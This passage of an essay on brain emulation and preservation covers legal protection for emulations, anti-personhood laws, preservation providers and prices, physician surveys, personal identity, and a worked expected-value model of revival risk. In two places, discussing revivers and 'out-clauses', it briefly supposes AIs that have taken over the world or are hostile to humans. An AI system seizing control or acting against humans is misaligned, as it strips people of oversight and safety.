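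Chomanski is sceptical of leaving protection to a single official body. Several studies have found that mandatory reporting and investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most. Treating an emulated mouse like a real one, as Sandberg proposes, might therefore give it no protection under that law.

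Chomanski would rather let emulations hire competing protection agencies, or choose their citizenship, so that they could leave a bad protector. This suits an emulation with savings and somewhere to go. Dev would have at most $5 a day to spend on security, and a stolen copy has no money and can't leave. For emulated animals, Chomanski also suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This would help damaged and captive human emulations more than the agencies would, because the victim doesn't have to pay or even speak. He admits that it would give the people who sue a reason to hope for abuse.

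### What laws against AI personhood would do

Idaho and Utah have already ruled out one kind of protection for artificial intelligence, legal personhood, as one contributor notes in *The stakes of AI moral status*, an online discussion. Idaho's 2022 law and Utah's 2024 law both list AI with animals and inanimate objects.

It is unclear whether laws like Idaho's cover emulations. Idaho's law is a single sentence and doesn't define artificial intelligence. The owner's lawyer could argue that any program that thinks is artificial and intelligent, and that the computer it runs on is an inanimate object anyway. The emulation's lawyer could answer that this intelligence is a human being's and nobody designed it, and that the legislators had other software in mind. The contributor notes that American courts have no settled test for who counts as a person, because they have decided cases about companies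 and fetuses on very narrow grounds.

Bills since then have used broader language. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, defines AI as software or machines that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions by computation. That describes a brain emulation almost perfectly. The bill would declare all such systems nonsentient and stop them from owning property, so an emulation in Ohio couldn't own its hardware, as Sandberg proposes it should. Its supporters sensibly want to keep companies from blaming their software for harm, but the bill could do that without mentioning sentience.

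A state can deny emulations personhood and still protect them. Idaho and Utah also deny personhood to animals, yet cruelty to animals is a crime in both states. Either legislature could forbid torturing emulations without changing its personhood law. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, want a broader principle of non-discrimination that would keep digital minds from becoming an abused caste just because they are machines. A cruelty law would be easier to pass, but it would leave the emulation dependent on a prosecutor willing to act. Under a law like Ohio's, the prosecutor would also have to persuade a court that something the state had declared nonsentient could suffer.

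## Whether being revived as an emulation would be good for the person

Some people alive today may become emulations, under laws that nobody has written yet. By 2020, about 3,100 people had arranged to have their bodies or brains preserved after death in the hope of revival, according to Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra (2021), in *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation*. Some hope that future doctors will repair their bodies, but someone could also scan a preserved brain and emulate it. Whether that would benefit the person who died depends partly on philosophical questions and partly on who revives them.

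### What people can buy

Cryonics, the older method, preserves people with cold. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* describes the procedure at Alcor, an American cryonics organisation. When a member dies, people nearby cool the body, inject a blood thinner and do chest compressions. Alcor's team then connects a heart bypass machine and replaces the blood, first with a clear solution and then with a kind of antifreeze, which limits ice damage when the body goes into liquid nitrogen at −196°C.

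Delay is the main problem. Within minutes of the heart stopping, the brain's small blood vessels begin to narrow and clot, so the antifreeze can't get through. *Nectome all that I know*, an April 2026 essay by a customer who visited the company Nectome, estimates that most cryonics customers wait more than a day.

Other providers use aldehydes, chemicals related to embalming fluid that lock proteins in place. Nectome's founder, Aurelia Song, won prizes for preserving rabbit and pig brains this way, well enough that researchers could trace the connections between neurons. Song writes in *Less Dead*, a March 2026 announcement from Nectome, that the procedure must start within twelve minutes of death. Nectome therefore takes no emergency cases. Its customers must be terminally ill, travel to Oregon and end their lives there with prescribed drugs.

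| Provider | Method | Price | Human patients so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcor | Antifreeze and liquid nitrogen | $80,000 (head) or $200,000 (body) | About 250 |
| Cryonics Institute | Antifreeze and liquid nitrogen | From $28,000 | About 250 |
| Sparks Brain Preservation | Aldehydes and refrigeration | $36,000 to $59,000 | 21 |
| Nectome | Aldehydes, antifreeze and storage at −32°C | $250,000 | None by April 2026 |

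Nectome's first commercial sale was the preservation of a dog. A later article, Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*, reports that the company still wasn't providing the service for humans. Nectome has tested the method on pigs, but the pigs were young and healthy and hadn't swallowed the drugs its customers will take. None of these organisations can revive anyone, and Nectome takes no position on whether revival should involve uploading.

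### How likely preservation is to work

In October 2025, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 334 US physicians for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026). They recruited and paid 150 primary care doctors and 184 specialists through an online platform. Of the physicians, 28% said it was somewhat or very plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival, and 47% said it was implausible.

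The researchers then described an elderly patient whose brain preservation began within minutes of a cardiac arrest. Scans and biopsies showed that the brain's structure was intact down to the synapses. They asked how likely it was that the brain still held a significant amount of the information needed for memory and personality, so that revival might be technologically possible, even in the distant future. The median answer was 25.5%. In an earlier survey by the same team, neuroscientists' median estimate was a 40% chance that today's methods, under ideal conditions, preserve a brain well enough for at least one possible kind of revival.

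These are high figures for something nobody has done, but they are informed guesses at best. Most physicians don't study how brains store memories. Those who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, perhaps because the evidence persuaded them, or because enthusiasts read more about it. The researchers aren't neutral. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book on why we should abolish death. Still, the result isn't especially favorable to preservation. Song says Nectome preserves all the information that revival would need, but the typical physician was doubtful even about a brain with every synapse in place.

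The 25.5% also covers only the first step. The organisation then has to keep the brain safe, and somebody has to develop the revival technology and choose to use it on this patient. *Nectome all that I know* gives the company a 40% chance of collapsing within fifty years, even without upheaval from AI, although someone else could then take over the bodies. If storage has a 50% chance of lasting long enough, and the technology has a 40% chance of being developed and used on the patient, the probability of revival is 0.255 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 5%. Nobody has good evidence for the 50% and 40% in this calculation. *Questioning assumptions*, an online case for funding preservation, calls the probability of revival the hardest part of such an estimate.

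### Whether the emulation would be the same person

A faithful emulation of a dead patient would remember the diagnosis, the goodbyes and falling asleep. It would believe that it was the patient whether or not this was true. Some of the surveyed physicians raised doubts that even a perfectly preserved brain would bring back the same person.

On the psychological view, a person survives if their memories, character and intentions carry on in the right way. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* calls its version "patternism", which holds that a self is a pattern that could exist in technology as well as in cells. In *Killed by bad philosophy*, the neuroscientist Hayworth (2010) therefore describes preservation followed by uploading as a cure for death. He thinks people who refuse it because of a mistaken theory of the self are making a tragic miscalculation.

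Some philosophers, such as Eric Olson, hold that each of us is a living human animal. An animal can survive losing its memory, but it can't become software. On this view, the original person has died, and the emulation is a new being with detailed but false beliefs about its past. The emulation might have a wonderful life, but that wouldn't benefit the person who died.

A third group thinks that a person is something beyond body and psychology, perhaps a soul. Neither they nor the emulation can tell whether the emulation has the patient's soul.

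Copying is a problem for the psychological view. Two emulations made from one scan would be two people, so they can't both be the patient, and there is no reason to pick one. The blogger Immanuel, in *Life Extension, Immortality and Ted Chiang*, says this looks "more like procreation than resurrection". Parfit concluded instead that we have reason to care about the psychological connection, and that whether the result is strictly the same person matters much less. He would say that if one emulation would have been as good as survival, making a second can't make the outcome as bad as death. This seems the best answer to the copying problem, but it won't persuade anyone who cares about their own stream of experience and doubts that a scan would continue it.

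Some people would accept an emulation that replaced their brain bit by bit while they stayed awake, but not one built from a scan of a dead brain. People who have their brains preserved could have the gradual version only if someone first revived them biologically. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argued in 2016 that preferring the gradual version is a fallacy, because the end result is the same.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation is death, and 27% that it is survival. The survey only measured opinions, but a customer who feels certain either way should probably be less certain.

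### The revival calculation

In *Cryonics*, the philosopher Story (2022) presents the usual argument for preservation as a wager. Someone who refuses it is certain to stay dead, while someone who accepts it might live again, so there seems to be nothing to lose. Story explains in a longer paper, also called *Cryonics*, that this would make preservation what game theory calls a "weakly dominant" choice, one that is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better. Story's "trap objection" is that a revived person might be stuck in a life worse than death. If that can happen, preservation isn't dominant, and the customer has to weigh the chances.

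Suppose Ruth, who is dying of cancer, counts a good year of human life as +1. She thinks an emulated life would last 300 subjective years. Each year would be worth +1 in a good life, +0.1 in a poor but acceptable one, and −20 in a terrible one. She puts the chance of revival at 5%. If she is revived, she thinks she has a 70% chance of the good life, 25% of the poor one and 5% of the terrible one. If she had a reliable way to stop running, she would end the terrible life after a year.

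| Outcome | Chance | Value if she can stop | Value if she can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revival | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Good life | 3.5% | +300 | +300 |
| Poor but acceptable life | 1.25% | +30 | +30 |
| Life below the zero level | 0.25% | −20 | −6,000 |
| Expected value | | +10.8 | −4.1 |

All the numbers are invented, but the last two columns differ only in whether she can end the emulation. If she can, preservation is worth about eleven good years to her, but if she can't, she should refuse it, because an outcome with a 1 in 400 chance is bad enough to outweigh the others.

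The chance of revival affects the size of these totals but not their signs. If it were 50% instead of 5%, they would be +108 and −41. A customer who thinks preservation almost certainly works therefore has more reason to worry about the trap. If Ruth thinks there is only a 50% chance that the emulation would be her, both totals halve from the standpoint of her self-interest. But a terrible life would still be terrible for the emulation if it were someone else, so if she cares about other people, she can't discount that risk in the same way.

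The result depends heavily on how bad a year can be. If Ruth rates the worst years at −5 rather than −20, even the column with no way out comes to +7.1. Hedonists who take torture seriously will rate them far below −20, and then even a tiny chance of such years outweighs the rest.

Preservation can be worthwhile even if Ruth wouldn't always be able to stop. On her original numbers, it is worthwhile as long as she could escape slightly more than a quarter of terrible lives. But the worst lives are likely to be the ones she couldn't escape. A badly damaged emulation may be unable to ask to stop, and a captor can restore a backup. An owner who would honour a request to stop is also less likely to have made her life terrible.

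Nectome's customers also give up the rest of their lives, and TORCH's *The stakes of deathlessness* asks whether readers would "die early in order to, perhaps, live". If Ruth loses three months that would have been half as good as time in a good year, she loses the equivalent of 0.125 good years. Assuming she can stop being emulated, the trade is good if her chance of revival is at least about one in 1,700. It also costs $250,000, which her children might put to better use.

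### Who would revive her, and why

The 5% chance of a terrible life is the number that Ruth knows least about. It depends on who revives her.

One reason for optimism is that reviving a person takes work, and few people would do it for someone they didn't care about. A world that revives the dead is also likely to be rich. In the BPS interview *I like being alive, and I'd like to stay that way!*, Zeleznikow-Johnston notes that insulin was extremely expensive in 1921 but later became cheap, and he expects that future societies could afford to revive everyone. *Questioning assumptions* suggests that $200 invested today might eventually pay for a revival. At 3% a year above inflation, it would grow to about $1.4 million in 300 years.

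*Planning for preservation in the age of AI*, an essay that Nectome paid for, adds that people in the future would want first-hand memories of our time. It suggests that even AIs that had taken over the world might keep preserved humans as an interesting record or to trade with aliens, and revive them long afterwards "for some strange purpose".

These reasons are less comforting than the essay makes them sound. Relatives want Ruth back for her own sake, but a historian may want to question her for a week, and a collector of minds may want something worse. Thau (2020) mentions that whoever revives preserved people might make them suffer. Emulation also weakens the argument from effort, because repairing a frozen body would take great effort for each patient, whereas a brain scan is a file that anyone who obtains it can run.

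The case for trusting the reviver is strongest soon after the technology works, while relatives and the storage organisation are still around and emulation is too expensive to do idly. But this is also when the technique is least reliable. In *Survey*, an online collection of the worst plausible futures in which cryonics works, one contributor imagines being among the first people revived. The process leaves the patient unable to speak, aware of what they have lost, and with an almost unlimited lifespan. Doctors eventually learn to repair the damage but can't restore the memories. With an emulation, engineers could start again from the scan, though that wouldn't help the damaged version.

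Nectome accepts people who donate their bodies for research, and *Nectome all that I know* explains that some of them might be the first to undergo experimental revival. It recommends volunteering both to people who want to advance the science and to people who can't afford the price. If many volunteer because they can't afford the price, the poorest patients will bear most of the risk while the richest wait for a mature technique.

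### Waking up alone

Even if the technique works and the reviver is kind, Ruth may wake up to find that everyone she loved is dead. To her it will feel as though she said goodbye to them minutes ago.

People do recover from losses like this, though slowly. Richard Lucas and colleagues followed thousands of Germans and reported in 2003 that widowed people took about eight years, on average, to get close to their earlier level of life satisfaction. An emulation running at 100 times human speed would go through eight subjective years in about a month, but that would do little for Ruth because she would still have to live through all eight.

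The title of the roboticist Rodney Brooks's post *Time traveling refugees* suggests another comparison. Like refugees, revived people would arrive in a strange society with outdated skills and no way home. A 2005 review by Mina Fazel and colleagues found that about one in twenty refugees in rich countries had major depression, while a 2020 review by Rebecca Blackmore and colleagues, which covered refugees and asylum seekers more widely, put the figure at nearly one in three. Even by the higher estimate, most did not have depression, though many had fled war or torture, which Ruth hasn't. But refugees usually have compatriots to talk to, so Ruth would do much better if somebody revived her husband or a group of her contemporaries at the same time.

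She would also need an income. Competing with other emulations for work could leave her on a subsistence wage, and the endowments that pay for storage wouldn't support her for long. *Nectome all that I know* estimates that Nectome will set aside about $30,000 per patient, enough to run her at human speed for about two years if hardware cost $40 a day.

None of this shows that she would be better off staying dead. Most people who lose their families and homes in a disaster carry on, and few of us think they are making a mistake. But we would be much more reluctant to create a child who was certain to go through the same thing. If the emulation is Ruth, reviving her continues her life, and the question is whether the rest of it would be worth living. If the emulation is someone else, the reviver is creating a new person who will start life grieving for Ruth's husband. A reviver who is unsure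 whether the emulation would be Ruth should therefore want its prospects to be more than barely acceptable.

If Ruth finds the twenty-third century unbearable, she can at least ask to go back into storage until her husband's emulation is ready, an option that no refugee or widow has.

### Why people decline

When researchers ask people why they haven't signed up for cryopreservation, few say they fear a fate worse than death. Gillett and colleagues collected 1,478 usable answers from Americans who responded to online classified advertisements in July 2020. Respondents could choose more than one reason: 49% had never thought about it, 39% said it was too expensive, 23% found it too complicated or didn't know how, 18% thought they could do it later, and 7% distrusted the providers.

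When asked about their worries, respondents gave answers closer to Ruth's. The most common worry, at 45%, was that their loved ones wouldn't be there when they woke up. The low chance of success worried 32%, 29% feared they wouldn't understand the society they woke up in, and 28% feared the process would hurt or be traumatic. People who feared death were no keener on preservation than others, but they worried more about pain and waking up without their families.

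The sample was young and poor, and the advertisement mentioned "brain freezing", so it probably drew people who already had opinions. The researchers all belonged to the European Biostasis Foundation. But the level of interest was similar in other surveys. Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation*, found that 20.1% of 249 Swiss adults were interested or had signed up, compared with 20% of the Americans and 22% in a German survey. Only 15.7% of the Swiss thought cryopreservation had a good chance of working. Some of them may see it as a long shot with nothing to lose, as in Story's wager.

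None of these surveys seems to have included a direct question about being trapped in a bad life, so they can't show how common that fear is. *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, an online discussion, reports that a few people have rejected cryonics because of it, and that the writer Julia Galef has expressed a similar worry. Of the Americans, 44% said they would be significantly more likely to sign up if they could specify the conditions of their revival, compared with 37% if the price were as low as that of cremation and 29% if their loved ones signed up too.

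### What instructions they can leave

Nectome plans to ask its customers, before they die, whether they would want to be revived as emulations. Song writes that customers will be able to forbid destructive uploading, allow it only after 100 years if nothing else has worked, or allow it once 1,000 other people have tried it and liked it. They can also name countries that their bodies must never enter. If Nectome is about to lose control of the bodies, for instance to a hostile government, each customer can choose in advance between being cremated and staying preserved under someone else's control.

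Waiting for 1,000 others to be revived first would be good protection if their reports were honest. If none of them had a terrible life, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%. On Ruth's numbers, with no way to stop, preservation is worth having as long as fewer than about 3.7% of revivals go terribly wrong, so she could go ahead with a wide margin. But "liked it" is a weak test, because someone could edit emulations to like it, and those that suffered most might never be counted. The rule also can't work for everybody, because if every customer insisted on it, nobody would be revived.

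An "out-clause", proposed in the online discussion, would let customers list the circumstances that should end their preservation, such as an approaching dictatorship or an AI hostile to humans. Whoever holds the body would have to recognise the danger while they still control it, and be willing to destroy a patient they have spent decades protecting. A false alarm would end Ruth's only chance of revival. But if she would be unable to end her life after revival, by her numbers it would still be right to act on a fairly weak warning, because even a 4% risk of a terrible life is too much.

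One participant in the discussion of worse-than-death outcomes thinks such requests would mostly help in mildly bad futures, where a revived person would only feel out of place. People in those futures would probably respect Ruth's wishes. In the worst futures, whoever had her brain would ignore them. The discussion also points out that living people could end up under the control of the same captors. But living people may see it coming and can still act for themselves, while Ruth would depend on a note and the people who keep it.

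Ruth's instruction could also keep her from a life she would have loved. Suppose she forbids uploading, biological revival turns out to be impossible, and by 2150 thousands of emulated people say they are delighted to be back. Pallies's argument about the sleeping father suggests that the objection to waking Ruth would be weaker if she could be expected to be glad afterward. But unlike Ruth, the father never asked not to be woken. And if she refused because she believed that an emulation would be somebody else, the emulation's gladness would not be evidence that she was wrong.
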